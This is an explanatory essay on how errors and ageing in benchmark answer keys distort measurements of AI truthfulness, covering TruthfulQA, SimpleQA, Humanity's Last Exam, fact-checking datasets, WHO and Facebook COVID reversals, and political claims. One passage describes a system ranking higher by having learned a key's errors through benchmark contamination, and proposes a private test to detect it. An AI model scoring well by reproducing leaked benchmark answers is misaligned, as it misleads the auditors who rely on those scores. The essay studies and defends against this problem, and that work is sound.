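One researcher saw 100 random questions, each with a true and a false answer from the key, and had to pick the true one. This researcher chose differently from the key on 7% of the questions. Lin and colleagues suspect that about half of these were real disagreements and the rest were slips, since the researcher spent less than two minutes on each question. The other researcher answered 250 questions without seeing the key. Lin and colleagues marked 6% of these answers false, and suspect that a third of those were real disagreements with the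 key.

Lin and colleagues then reworded 43 questions to make them clearer. Without accounting for that improvement, they estimate that people who read the instructions would disagree with their evaluations on 2–6% of questions. They doubt that anyone could get this below 0.5% for questions phrased the way people talk. The estimate is rough because it relies on two people and on the researchers' own judgment of which disagreements were mistakes.

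Bang and colleagues report a much higher figure, but it measures something else. They scored a Llama 3.1 model with a common multiple-choice method, which computes the probability the model assigns to each listed answer and treats the most probable one as its choice. They then had the model write full answers. More than 200 responses that the multiple-choice method had marked wrong, about a quarter of the test, could have been factually correct.

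Most of this gap may not come from the answer key. A model may rate a false option as more probable because of the option's tone, yet write a true answer when it isn't choosing between options. But the key does cause some of the gap, because in places it lists "I have no comment" as the correct answer, which penalises a model for giving a real one.

### Benchmarks for fact-checking software

Automated audits such as FActScore and SAFE use a language model to judge whether a source supports a claim. Researchers test these models on benchmarks labeled by human annotators. The annotators only have to decide whether a given text supports a statement, not whether the statement is true, but re-checks have still found many errors in their labels.

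Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, ran four language models on 1,749 items collected from 14 such benchmarks. On 40% of the items, at least one model's answer differed from the human label. Three AI judges then assessed the models' reasoning, and the researchers inspected the 344 items where all three approved of it.

The inspection found 117 wrong labels, or 6.7% of the collection, and 159 ambiguous items, or 9.1%. The models were at fault on the other 68 inspected items. In one ambiguous case, the right label depended on whether the reader knew that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Each item took about four minutes to inspect, and the two people assigned to it initially agreed only about half the time.

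Seo and colleagues warn against applying the combined 16% to the original benchmarks. They had already discarded about 42% of the examples because the statements were too vague to verify, and had sampled the rest to balance the labels. They also did not inspect about four fifths of the collection, so it may contain more errors.

Nahum and colleagues took 160 items from each of four datasets and had a group of language models relabel them. Two of the researchers then judged the disputed items without seeing either label. The original label was wrong on 6% of items in PAWS, a dataset of paraphrases, 8% in VitaminC, 17% in MNBM and 21% in BEGIN. Because the samples were small, the true rate for all of BEGIN could be as low as 16%.

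The language models helped find these errors but were often wrong themselves. Based on the published rates, the researchers sided with the models in slightly less than half of the disputes. When the models were more than 95% confident, they were right in over two thirds of disputes.

Both groups inspected only items on which a model contradicted the label, so they could not find wrong labels that all the models agreed with. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) avoided this problem for one set of questions about images by relabelling every question it kept.

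### SimpleQA and its verified edition

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024 as a test of 4,326 short factual questions, each meant to have a single answer. Google researchers later cut it to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). They dropped most of the questions because they were repetitive, came from websites that restrict AI companies' use of their content, or upset the balance of topics. For example, 119 of the originals asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. The cut therefore doesn't show that three quarters of the questions were faulty.

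Those cuts left 1,218 questions, which Haas and colleagues checked against several sources. They removed 12% of them: 101 because the question was ambiguous or the sources gave different answers, and another 44 because the sources disagreed about a number. The share of such questions is probably lower in the original SimpleQA, because when Haas and colleagues removed repetitive questions and balanced the topics, they preferred to keep questions that three leading models got wrong. A bad key is one reason a model gets a question wrong.

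They also set an acceptable range for numerical answers. According to the original key, the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 200 stars an hour by 1913. One model answered three a minute, which is 180 an hour, and the automatic grader sometimes accepted this and sometimes rejected it.

The repairs raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It scored 54.0 on the 1,218 questions, on a scale that combines its accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on those it tried to answer. Removing the questions with conflicting sources raised the score to 56.5, and accepting ranges raised it to 58.4. Haas and colleagues then discarded 73 questions that the leading models all got right, which lowered the score to 55.6. Gemini had scored 55.1 on the original SimpleQA, so comparing only the original and final scores would hide the effect of the errors.

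### Humanity's Last Exam

The highest error estimates are for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to examine the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the benchmark's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

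Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the benchmark, responded with its own checks and added the results to the benchmark's paper. Experts disagreed with the key on 18% of a health-focused subset. When one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed, the figure rose to 25%. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how many experts must object. An auditor whose standard is expert consensus would want more than one objection before changing a key, but one expert with a decisive paper could be enough for an auditor who judges against the facts.

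Researchers at Alibaba later checked the whole benchmark in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), using outside experts, repeated attempts by AI models and a final decision by their own specialists. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain because the experts could not agree or lacked the knowledge to decide.

A revised question did not necessarily have a wrong answer, because each question comes with a worked solution, and ten of the 19 kinds of defect on the Alibaba list concern that solution. The effect on scores is a better clue to how many questions were faulty. Eight models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average on the new edition, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. If both gains cover the same set of questions, and all of the improvement came from the faulty ones, between 18% and 33%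 of the questions were faulty. The Scale AI and FutureHouse estimates both fall within this range, although they cover only certain fields.

Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, which compete on benchmarks like this one, and AI models contributed to the revisions. Some of the gain could come from revisions that brought the keys closer to the answers models tend to give.

Mathematics benchmarks also contain errors, even though a proof can settle the answer. By the time Epoch AI, a research institute, published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* in June 2026, it had corrected errors in 42% of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark. That figure covers errors of any kind, so the share of problems with a wrong answer could be lower.

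### Why difficult benchmarks contain more errors

Some answer keys are wrong because experts find it hard to check questions at the edge of their field. Selecting questions that models get wrong adds more errors. Humanity's Last Exam was designed so that leading models would fail, and SimpleQA's annotators replaced questions that four OpenAI models consistently got right. A question with a wrong key easily passes such a filter, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong.

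Suppose people write 1,000 draft questions and get the key wrong on 50. A model correctly answers 80% of the 950 questions with correct keys and never matches a wrong key. It is marked wrong on 190 of those 950 questions and on all 50 with wrong keys. If the makers keep only these 240 questions, the share with a wrong key rises from 5% to 21%.

With a model that answers 90% correctly, the error rate would be 34%. Filtering therefore produces worse keys as models improve, unless the makers check the surviving questions again. They would need to be more careful in that check than when they wrote the drafts, because errors are much more common among the surviving questions.

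### How a 5% error rate affects the score

Suppose a benchmark's key is wrong on 5% of items, the errors are unrelated to which items are difficult for the system, and the system never gives the key's wrong answer. If the system answers 97% of items truthfully and states a falsehood on the other 3%, all of those falsehoods are marked false. So are 5% of its true answers, which adds 0.05 × 97% = 4.85%. Its recorded falsity rate is therefore 7.85%, and about 62% of the answers recorded as false are actually true.

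The same calculation for other systems gives:

| Truthful answers | Actual falsehoods | True answers marked false | Recorded falsity rate | Share of recorded falsehoods that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 3.5% | 33.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 4.5% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 97% | 3% | 4.85% | 7.85% | 62% |
| 99% | 1% | 4.95% | 5.95% | 83% |

The number of true answers that the key marks false barely changes from row to row, but the number of actual falsehoods falls. Key errors therefore make up a growing share of the answers marked false.

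In the TruthfulQA study, Lin and colleagues marked 6% of their human participant's answers false and suspected that a third of these were disagreements with the answer key. The best AI system they tested gave false answers to 42% of the questions. If disagreements with the key also affected about 2% of its answers, they explained only about a twentieth of its recorded falsehoods. Systems have improved a great deal since then. Those that NewsBench tested in May 2026 had recorded falsity rates between 0.85% and 4.3%, so even a 1% rate of wrong verdicts would be large by comparison.

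Errors in the answer key also make progress look smaller than it is. A developer who improves a system from 97% to 99% truthful has removed two thirds of its falsehoods, but the recorded falsehood rate falls by only about a quarter, from 7.85% to 5.95%. If the developer trains the 97% system on these verdicts, the training will penalize more true answers than false ones.

### Correcting the recorded rate

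An auditor who knows roughly how often the key is wrong can adjust for it. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is, and the standard solution is a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. The formula uses the test's sensitivity and specificity. For an answer key, sensitivity is the share of false answers that the key marks false, and specificity is the share of true answers that it marks true.

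If *f* is the true falsity rate, the recorded rate consists of the false answers that the key catches and the true ones that it wrongly marks:

recorded rate = sensitivity × *f* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *f*)

Solving for *f* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the key marks every false answer false, so sensitivity is 1. It marks 95% of true answers true, so specificity is 0.95. The corrected rate is (0.0785 + 0.95 − 1) / (1 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0285 / 0.95 = 0.03, which is the 3% the example started with.

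The auditor has to know the specificity quite precisely. Otherwise the correction is least precise for the best systems, which need it most. Suppose the auditor knows only that the key is wrong on 2% to 6% of items, the range Lin and colleagues gave for disagreement with their labels. The specificity could then be anywhere from 0.94 to 0.98, and the better system's corrected rate anywhere from about 2% to 6%. For the system that is truthful on 70% of items, the same uncertainty gives a range of 29% to 32%, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

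A larger re-check would help, but an auditor would have to examine about 1,800 randomly chosen items to estimate a 5% error rate to within one percentage point. TruthfulQA has fewer than half that many questions. For a benchmark that small, it makes more sense to re-check every item and repair the key, or to let people challenge its labels, as DeepFact does.

The formula also gives only a total, so a developer cannot use it to find which of the statements recorded as false were actually true. If an auditor uses the same sensitivity and specificity for every system, the correction never changes their ranking.

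### When a less truthful system ranks higher

A ranking can still be wrong, because errors in the answer key do not affect all systems equally. Lin and colleagues warn that differences in evaluation could explain very small gaps between TruthfulQA scores. Large gaps can also mislead if one system has learned the key's errors.

Suppose two systems are scored against a key that is wrong on 5% of items. System A, from the earlier example, is truthful on 97% of items and never gives the key's wrong answers. System B is as good as A wherever the key is right, but gives the key's answer wherever it is wrong.

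| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual falsity rate | 3% | 7.85% |
| Recorded falsity rate | 7.85% | 2.85% |
| Rate after the correction, with specificity 0.95 and sensitivity 1 | 3% | −2.3% |

B states falsehoods more than twice as often as A, but its recorded rate is less than half of A's. The correction makes things worse by giving B an impossible negative rate, because the auditor assumed that the key catches all of B's falsehoods when it catches only about 36% of them. The auditor can at least tell from a negative rate that an assumption was wrong.

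Even if B repeated only one in five of the errors, its recorded rate would be 6.85% and its actual rate about 4%, so it would still rank above A.

A system can learn a key's errors in several ways. Developers may include a published benchmark in the training data. Bang and colleagues think this has happened with TruthfulQA. The system may also learn from the same source the key relies on, such as Wikipedia, and pick up the same mistakes. Or the same annotators may have labelled the training and test examples. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021) notes that researchers usually treat test labels as correct even though they probably contain the same kinds of error as the training labels.

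The re-check by Nahum and colleagues suggests how much label errors can change scores. They compared nine models, including DeBERTa-v3, a small model they had trained on the original labels of the same four datasets. Each score is how often a model rates a supported statement above an unsupported one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Against the original labels, DeBERTa-v3 scored 0.84 and came second, ahead of GPT-4 at 0.81. Against the corrected labels, it fell to 0.80 and eighth place, while GPT-4 rose to 0.93 and first place.

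GPT-4 helped choose which labels the experts re-checked, which may have favoured it. But GPT-4o's score also rose, from 0.81 to 0.91, though it had no part in the choice. A second model trained on the original labels fell only from 0.93 to 0.91, perhaps because it had first learned a similar task from other data. So training on flawed labels doesn't always lower a model's rank, and the rankings alone don't prove that DeBERTa had learned the errors. But Nahum and colleagues found that removing or reversing suspicious training labels improved their trained models by up to 4%.

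The ranking changed less when Seo and colleagues corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous items. MiniCheck, a small model built to check claims against documents, dropped from second to fifth of nine, and OpenAI's o1 moved from third to second. MiniCheck had done much better than o1 on the ambiguous items, but this is little evidence of which is the better verifier. A leading language model had contradicted the label on every ambiguous item, so models like o1 were likely to score badly on them.

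An auditor can test directly whether a system has learned the answer key's errors by keeping a private list of items on which the key is known to be wrong. A truthful system should give the key's answer on very few of them. If a system gives the key's answer on 40 of 50, the auditor should suspect that it has seen the key or learned from the same faulty sources, and should not rank it on the uncorrected benchmark.

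## Science that changes after the statement was made

Some of the wrong answers in an answer key were right when they were written, and others were the best anyone could have given at the time. An auditor who finds that an old verdict no longer holds needs to know what changed, because the correction depends on it.

Sometimes the world has changed. For example, India has replaced China as the most populous country. The old verdict was right for its date and should stand. The auditor only has to write a new answer and add a date to the question.

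In other cases, only the evidence has changed. An auditor who marked "bacteria cause ulcers" false in 1985 was wrong at the time, because bacteria were already causing ulcers when gastroenterologists blamed acid. The auditor should reverse such a verdict retroactively and refund any penalty for falsity.

Definitions change too. In 2006 astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that leaves out Pluto. A statement made in 2000 that the solar system has nine planets was true as listeners then understood the word, and the new definition did not make it false. The auditor should keep the old verdict and record which definition it relied on.

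### Benchmarks that go out of date

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how many answers had gone out of date in five popular benchmarks released between 2017 and 2023. They used a language model to pick out questions with a checkable answer that can change. They then searched the web on 18 and 19 July 2025 for current answers and compared these with the answer keys. One of the benchmarks, SelfAware, still listed China as the most populous country.

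| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated answers among these | Outdated answers among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.2% | 37% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 13.8% | 64% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 10.2% | 24% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 19.6% | 37% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 11.2% | 28% | 3.2% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Its figures are the ones comparable to the error rates of other answer keys, and they are much less alarming than those in the middle column.

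Even so, the figures are probably too high. When people checked 105 of the web answers, about 10% were wrong, and a wrong web answer makes a correct answer key look outdated. If every such error had this effect, TruthfulQA's 37% would really be about 29%. BoolQ's 64% is also doubtful because its questions take a yes or a no, so nearly two thirds of the answers would have had to flip. The published figures for BoolQ and Natural Questions also match one tested model's accuracy on those benchmarks to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

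The study counts every mismatch as ageing, whether the world changed, new research overturned the answer, or the answer key was wrong from the start. It therefore cannot show how often scientific conclusions change.

Jiang and colleagues also tested eight language models from 2023 and 2024. Depending on the model and the benchmark, the key marked a current answer wrong on 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. The effect on a whole benchmark was largest for TruthfulQA, where OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini lost credit on about 37 of 817 questions, or 4.5 percentage points. On TriviaQA the same model lost about 0.4 points. GPT-4o-mini gave current answers more often than the other models on all five benchmarks, and on four of them it also had the highest rate of current answers marked wrong.

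An outdated key can also reward a model for an outdated answer. In 70% of the comparisons, the models agreed with current facts more often than with the key, so updating the key would have raised their scores. In the other 30%, updating it would have lowered the scores or left them unchanged.

BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and the passages made the models' answers more out of date. Without them, one Qwen model agreed with current facts slightly more often than with the answer key, but with them it agreed with the key more often, by 12 percentage points. Relying on the passage can be reasonable, because a person who supplies one may want an answer based on it. But a search assistant that relies on an old page to answer a question about today has made a mistake.

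RealTimeQA and FreshQA keep updating their questions or answers. An auditor who uses such a benchmark has to re-test older systems on each new edition before comparing them with newer ones.

### How often accepted treatments fail

An auditor can often tell in advance which facts will change, such as who leads a country, but predicting which accepted findings will be overturned is much harder. Medical researchers have counted how often this happens to treatments. They call it a medical reversal when a randomised trial finds that a practice already in use is no better than an earlier or lesser one.

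In 2013 Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed ten years of articles in a leading medical journal. According to *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*, 27% of the original articles re-examined an established practice, and 40% of those found evidence for a reversal.

Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, extended the count of reversals to JAMA, the Lancet and later years of the New England Journal of Medicine. They found 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices, 1,644 of which tested practices already in use. After excluding 19 apparent reversals that systematic reviews had refuted, they counted 396 reversals, which is 13% of all the trials and 24% of those that tested an established practice.

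One of the clearer cases is compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't. The stockings also caused skin damage and other harm.

Other reversals do not show that the earlier claim was false. Herrera-Perez and colleagues count a trial of yearly mammograms for women in their forties as a reversal because it found no statistically significant difference in breast cancer deaths. But those deaths were 17% lower in the screened group, with a margin of error from a 34% reduction to a 4% increase. An auditor could conclude from this trial that the benefit was unproven, but not that there was no benefit. Systematic reviews had confirmed only 209 of the 396 reversals, so counting those alone would roughly halve the rate.

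The rate also varies by field. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* reports 64 reversals among the 495 trials of established practices that leading cancer journals published from 2009 to 2018, a rate of 13%.

None of these rates applies to well-established textbook claims. Researchers choose which practices to test, and they have more reason to test the doubtful ones. Suppose doctors use 1,000 established practices, researchers test the 100 they trust least, and 24 fail. If the other 900 are sound, only 2.4% of the practices were mistaken. Journal editors also select which trials to publish, a limitation that Herrera-Perez and colleagues acknowledge. Their study also counted a practice as established even if few doctors used it outside trials, which is a much weaker standard than expert consensus.

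It is also unusually easy to be wrong about whether a treatment works. Doctors often adopt treatments because the biology sounds plausible or because patients who received them did better, and a randomised trial may be the first serious test. By contrast, every transfusion and heart operation relies on the textbook claim that the heart pumps blood around the body, so an error would have become obvious long ago.

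Replication projects, in which researchers repeat published experiments, have a similar limitation. They usually test findings from single studies, and a failed replication may show only that a new finding never had much support. An auditor who applied either kind of rate to textbooks would withhold many sound verdicts.

### "COVID-19 is NOT airborne"

The World Health Organization (WHO) several times changed its account of how COVID-19 spreads. On 28 March, WHO (2020) posted "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne" on Twitter and said that the virus travels mainly in droplets too heavy to hang in the air.

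WHO's scientific guidance was more careful. *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), first published on 27 March and updated two days later, said that airborne spread might be possible during some medical procedures, such as inserting a breathing tube. It noted that an analysis of 75,465 cases in China had not reported airborne transmission. The virus had survived in fine particles for up to three hours in a laboratory experiment, but WHO pointed out that the machine producing them did not mimic a human cough. An auditor who had chosen WHO as the authoritative source would therefore have reached different verdicts on airborne spread during these procedures, depending on whether they consulted the post or the guidance.

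Some experts already disagreed with the post. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that two aerosol specialists, Junji Cao and Lidia Morawska, discussed the danger of airborne spread on 7 February 2020. Medical Brief reports that Morawska's group emailed WHO on 1 April and met its officials by video two days later. Lustig Vijay (2020) reports in *WHO Concedes Airborne Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* that almost 240 scientists publicly criticised the agency in July, and that three days later it conceded that it could not rule out short-range aerosol transmission.

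*Changing views of how COVID spreads*, a timeline of WHO's statements, records how the agency's position later changed. In October 2020 WHO said that aerosol transmission can occur in places such as restaurants and choir practices. On 30 April 2021 it acknowledged that aerosols can stay in the air or travel farther than a metre. On 23 December 2021 it first called this long-range spread in ordinary indoor settings "airborne".

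An auditor judging the claim that COVID-19 is airborne would have reached these verdicts:

| Reference standard | 28 March 2020 | 9 July 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts, as best anyone can establish them | Not established | Not established, but outbreaks in restaurants and choirs pointed to it | True |
| Expert consensus | No verdict, since specialists disagreed | No verdict | True |
| Authoritative source (WHO) | False, by the post | No longer false, but not yet supported | True |
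| None (verdict withheld) | No verdict | No verdict | No reason left to withhold one |

The definition changed as well. In March 2020 WHO used "airborne" for spread by particles smaller than five micrometres that stay in the air and infect people more than a metre away. WHO's *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology* (2024) drops the size cut-off and counts inhaled particles as airborne whether they travelled a short or a long distance. Catching the virus by inhaling it half a metre from an infected person is therefore airborne transmission under the 2024 terms but not under the 2020 ones.

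WHO could not defend its post by pointing to the new definition, because the spread beyond one metre that it acknowledged in April 2021 also counts as airborne under the old one. An auditor should therefore treat the post as a superseded claim and correct the verdict for every date since March 2020. Nogrady (2024) reports in *The World Health Organization was criticized for being too slow* that virologists now accept that the virus spreads mostly through inhaled small particles. The exact share is still uncertain, and according to the WHO report, the main route of such infections is still hard to measure.

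Whether WHO was to blame is a separate question. Mitchell Schwaber, a physician who advises the agency, told Nature that he didn't think anybody had "dropped the ball". That is a reasonable view of the guidance, which described the current evidence and its limits. The post is harder to defend because it presented an absence of reports as a fact, in capital letters. In March 2020, an AI system that repeated the post would have failed a test for overconfidence, but one that repeated the guidance would probably have passed.

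### Facebook and the man-made virus

On 8 February 2021, after consulting WHO and other health bodies, Facebook began removing posts that claimed COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". It stopped on 26 May. In *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, a statement the company kept updating, Rosen (2020) attributes the reversal to "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19" and to advice from public health experts. Cyprus Mail's *Facebook no longer removes posts calling the coronavirus man made* (2021) links it to President Biden's order for US intelligence agencies to review the virus's origin.

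The reason Facebook gave for lifting the ban had already applied when it imposed the ban. According to WHO (2025), a joint mission of international and Chinese experts was in China investigating the virus's origin in January and February 2021. Neither the virus nor the meaning of "man-made" had changed, and Facebook cited no new evidence that anyone had made the virus. Most likely, the February verdict was too confident from the start. An auditor should withdraw such a verdict without declaring the claim true.

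Facebook's wording made the mistake easier to make. Al Jazeera's *البيت الأبيض يكشف خيوطا جديدة عن انتشار فيروس كورونا* explains that a natural virus collected from animals could also escape from a laboratory. The evidence against engineering is stronger than the evidence against an accident. In a US assessment declassified in 2023, nearly all intelligence agencies judged that the virus was not genetically engineered, but they were divided over whether it came from an animal or a laboratory accident.

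For the claim that the virus is man-made, the standards give these verdicts:

| Reference standard | 8 February 2021 | 26 May 2021 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts, as best anyone can establish them | Unlikely, but not ruled out | Unlikely, but not ruled out | Still not established |
| Expert consensus | False, if the health bodies Facebook consulted spoke for the field | Doubtful, with reviews under way | Probably false, though some researchers disagree |
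| Authoritative source (Facebook's list) | False | No verdict | No verdict, unless the auditor chooses another source |
| None (verdict withheld) | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

The origin of the virus is also still unresolved. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group of 27 experts concluded that the available evidence favours natural spillover from animals, but WHO's director-general kept the laboratory hypothesis open. China had not shared genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety at the city's laboratories.

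People who study the same public evidence still reach opposite conclusions about Covid's origin. In *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses*, Weissman (2026) calculates odds that strongly favour a research-related origin, based on clues including features of the virus's genome and the location of the first outbreak. This is one person's preprint, and such odds depend heavily on how much weight each clue is given. A Los Angeles Times opinion column, *Trump administration renews its attack on Anthony Fauci with a discredited claim* (2026), maintains that no scientific evidence for a leak has ever emerged. An auditor would have trouble justifying a flat "true" or "false" verdict on the origin as a whole.

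Lifting the ban does not discredit the rest of Facebook's list. The company added the claim that vaccines cause autism on the same day as the claim that the virus was man-made, and the evidence against the vaccine claim was far stronger. An auditor who learns that one entry was premature should re-check the others separately.

### Four dates for one verdict

To correct a verdict later, an auditor needs to have recorded when the AI system's training data ended, when the system made the statement, how recent the auditor's evidence was, and when they issued the verdict.

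Suppose a chatbot whose training data ended on 30 April 2020 told a user on 1 November 2020 that there was no evidence of aerosol spread outside hospitals. In January 2022, an auditor judges the statement on evidence up to the end of 2021. The auditor should use all of that evidence to decide whether the statement was false about the situation on 1 November 2020, but should consider only what was known by that date when deciding whether the system was negligent.

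On 20 October, WHO had acknowledged aerosol spread in restaurants and choir practices. If the chatbot could search the web, it should have found this. If it couldn't, its training cutoff excuses it for not knowing, but it still shouldn't have answered so confidently. The subject was changing every month, so it should have told the user that its information was six months old.

The date of the evidence is the easiest to leave out because it often seems the same as the date of the verdict. But an auditor may issue a verdict in January using a review that ended the previous summer. If an important trial appeared in between, only the date of the evidence shows that the auditor has to recheck the verdict.

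With these dates, an auditor can keep falsity and blame apart:

| Statement | Support then | Support now | Was it false? | Was the system to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Vaccines do not cause autism" (2020) | Strong | Strong | No | No |
| "Excess acid causes most stomach ulcers" (1985) | Accepted by most specialists | Overturned | Yes | No |
| "COVID-19 is not airborne" (March 2020) | WHO's post, but thin evidence | Overturned | Yes | For overconfidence |
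| "A bacterium causes most stomach ulcers" (1985) | One study showing a correlation | Strong, for patients at that time | No | For overconfidence |
| "COVID-19 is man-made" (February 2021) | Weak | Weak and disputed | Unknown | For overconfidence |
| "Drinking bleach cures COVID-19" (2020) | None | None | Yes | Yes |

The system that named a bacterium in 1985 should have any penalty for falsity reversed, since its claim was true. The case for also reversing a penalty for overconfidence is less clear. Reversing both would reward lucky guesses, but otherwise the system would still be penalized for having been right early. A sensible compromise would be to make the penalty for overconfidence much smaller than the one for falsity, and to reverse only the penalty for falsity.

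NewsBench judges a claim by the information available on the date of the answer, so a superseded claim can stay "true" in its records. Its falsity rates are therefore closer to a measure of how often systems are to blame for an error than to a count of their false statements. This works for comparing current systems, but a developer who trains a new model on old NewsBench verdicts could teach it claims that have since been overturned.

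An auditor could measure how often new evidence overturns verdicts by drawing 1,000 from five years ago, judging them again on today's evidence, and recording why any verdict changed. If new evidence had overturned only two or three, it would be enough to judge each statement once, as of the date it was made. If it had overturned 50, the auditor would need to review verdicts regularly, starting with the fields where this happened most often. A second study could ask users whether they take an undated answer to describe the world today or at the time the system's training ended. If nearly all of them assume today, an auditor should mark an outdated answer false even if it was correct at the training cutoff.

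## Politically disputed claims and who may settle them

New evidence eventually settled how COVID-19 spreads. Some political disputes continue after the evidence is available because the disputed sentence combines a factual claim, a definition and a value judgement, and evidence can settle only the factual claim.

The claim "The 2017 US tax law was unfair because most of its benefits went to the rich" depends partly on who counts as rich. In December 2017 the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, estimated that the top fifth of households by income would get about 65% of the tax savings in 2018, and the top 1% about 20%. By that estimate, most of the savings went to the rich if "the rich" means the top fifth, but not if it means the top 1%. Someone could accept these figures and still think the law fair, because people with high incomes pay most of the income tax.

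| Part of the sentence | The facts | Expert consensus | Authoritative source | Withholding a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the savings were distributed | Can judge it, within the error of the estimates | Can judge it where economists agree | Can judge it if the source has a sound tax model | Appropriate only if good estimates conflict |
| Who counts as rich | Can show only how people use the word | Can supply the cut-offs economists use | Can fix a definition for the audit | Unnecessary if the auditor reports a verdict for each definition |
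| Whether the law was unfair | Cannot judge it | Can show only what experts value | Can show only what its author values | Appropriate |

Even the factual part depends on an assumption. The law cut the tax on company profits, and the Tax Policy Center assumes that owners of capital get most of that benefit. An economist who thinks wages would rise more would estimate that the benefit is spread more evenly.

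The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that opposes much government regulation, objects to the assumption that there is a "natural and easily determinable distinction between fact and opinion". As the tax example shows, this distinction can take work to draw, but an auditor can often do it. An auditor who refused to assess the sentence would have to pass an AI system that said the top 1% got 90% of the savings. One who marked the whole sentence false would present an opinion about fairness as a factual finding. The auditor should therefore publish a separate result for each part, so that a developer can see which one failed.

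### What agreement between fact-checkers shows

Fact-checkers have argued about these difficulties for years. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler accuse them of treating ambiguous political questions as if they had plain factual answers. They object that fact-checkers choose statements without a systematic method, combine several claims under one rating, and rate predictions and causal claims that nobody can verify.

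In 2008 PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, rated one such prediction true: Barack Obama's promise that people could keep health plans they liked. In 2013, after insurers had cancelled millions of plans, it named a later version of the promise the "Lie of the Year". The two ratings are consistent in a narrow sense, because the first concerned a campaign proposal and the second a law in force. But a reader in 2008 could easily have taken "true" as a forecast.

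Michelle Amazeen replied to Uscinski and Butler in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015). She argues that they drew examples from outlets that do not regularly check facts, the kind of selective sampling they criticise, and did not count how often the faults they describe occur. She also presents a study in which dedicated fact-checkers were highly consistent with one another. Uscinski answered the same year that shared political biases could explain this consistency as easily as access to the truth could.

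Later studies of agreement between fact-checkers seem to contradict each other. Chloe Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker. Only about one statement in ten had a rating from both, and on those, agreement corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.52 out of 1. The outlets agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on intermediate ratings such as "half true". *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023), by Lee, Xiong and colleagues, collected 22,349 articles from PolitiFact and Snopes, a site best known for investigating rumours. Both sites had checked 749 of the same claims, and after adjustment for minor differences in the ratings, their verdicts conflicted on only one.

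Much of the contrast probably comes from the samples and the scoring. Lim studied statements by politicians, who often word claims to be technically defensible, whereas Snopes checks many viral hoaxes. Lim also counted small differences on the rating scale that Lee and colleagues adjusted for. In a sample of hoaxes, raw agreement can also be high by chance, because most of the claims are false. Two checkers who each labelled 90% of claims false at random would agree on 82% of them, with a kappa of 0.

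Both studies cover only claims that two outlets chose to check, which are probably easier to check than most. The studies support using fact-checkers as a reference for plain falsehoods, but offer little support for using them to decide whether a claim is half true or mostly false.

Neither study rules out the shared bias that Uscinski raises. An auditor could test for it by writing pairs of statements with equally strong evidence, one embarrassing to each party, and giving them to fact-checkers who do not know the purpose. If the checkers rated the statements embarrassing to one party more harshly, their agreement with each other would not show that their ratings were unbiased.

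### Political lean in truthfulness data

An AI system can also pick up a political lean from data that contains very little politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models on datasets of true and false statements, including TruthfulQA. A reward model scores text, and developers use the scores to train a language model. The researchers then had these models score more than 13,000 pairs of political statements written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, each pair with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic.

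The reward models tended to score the left-leaning statement higher. The lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues looked for explicit political content in the training data and found too little to explain the result. Reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left, and the lean was stronger in larger ones.

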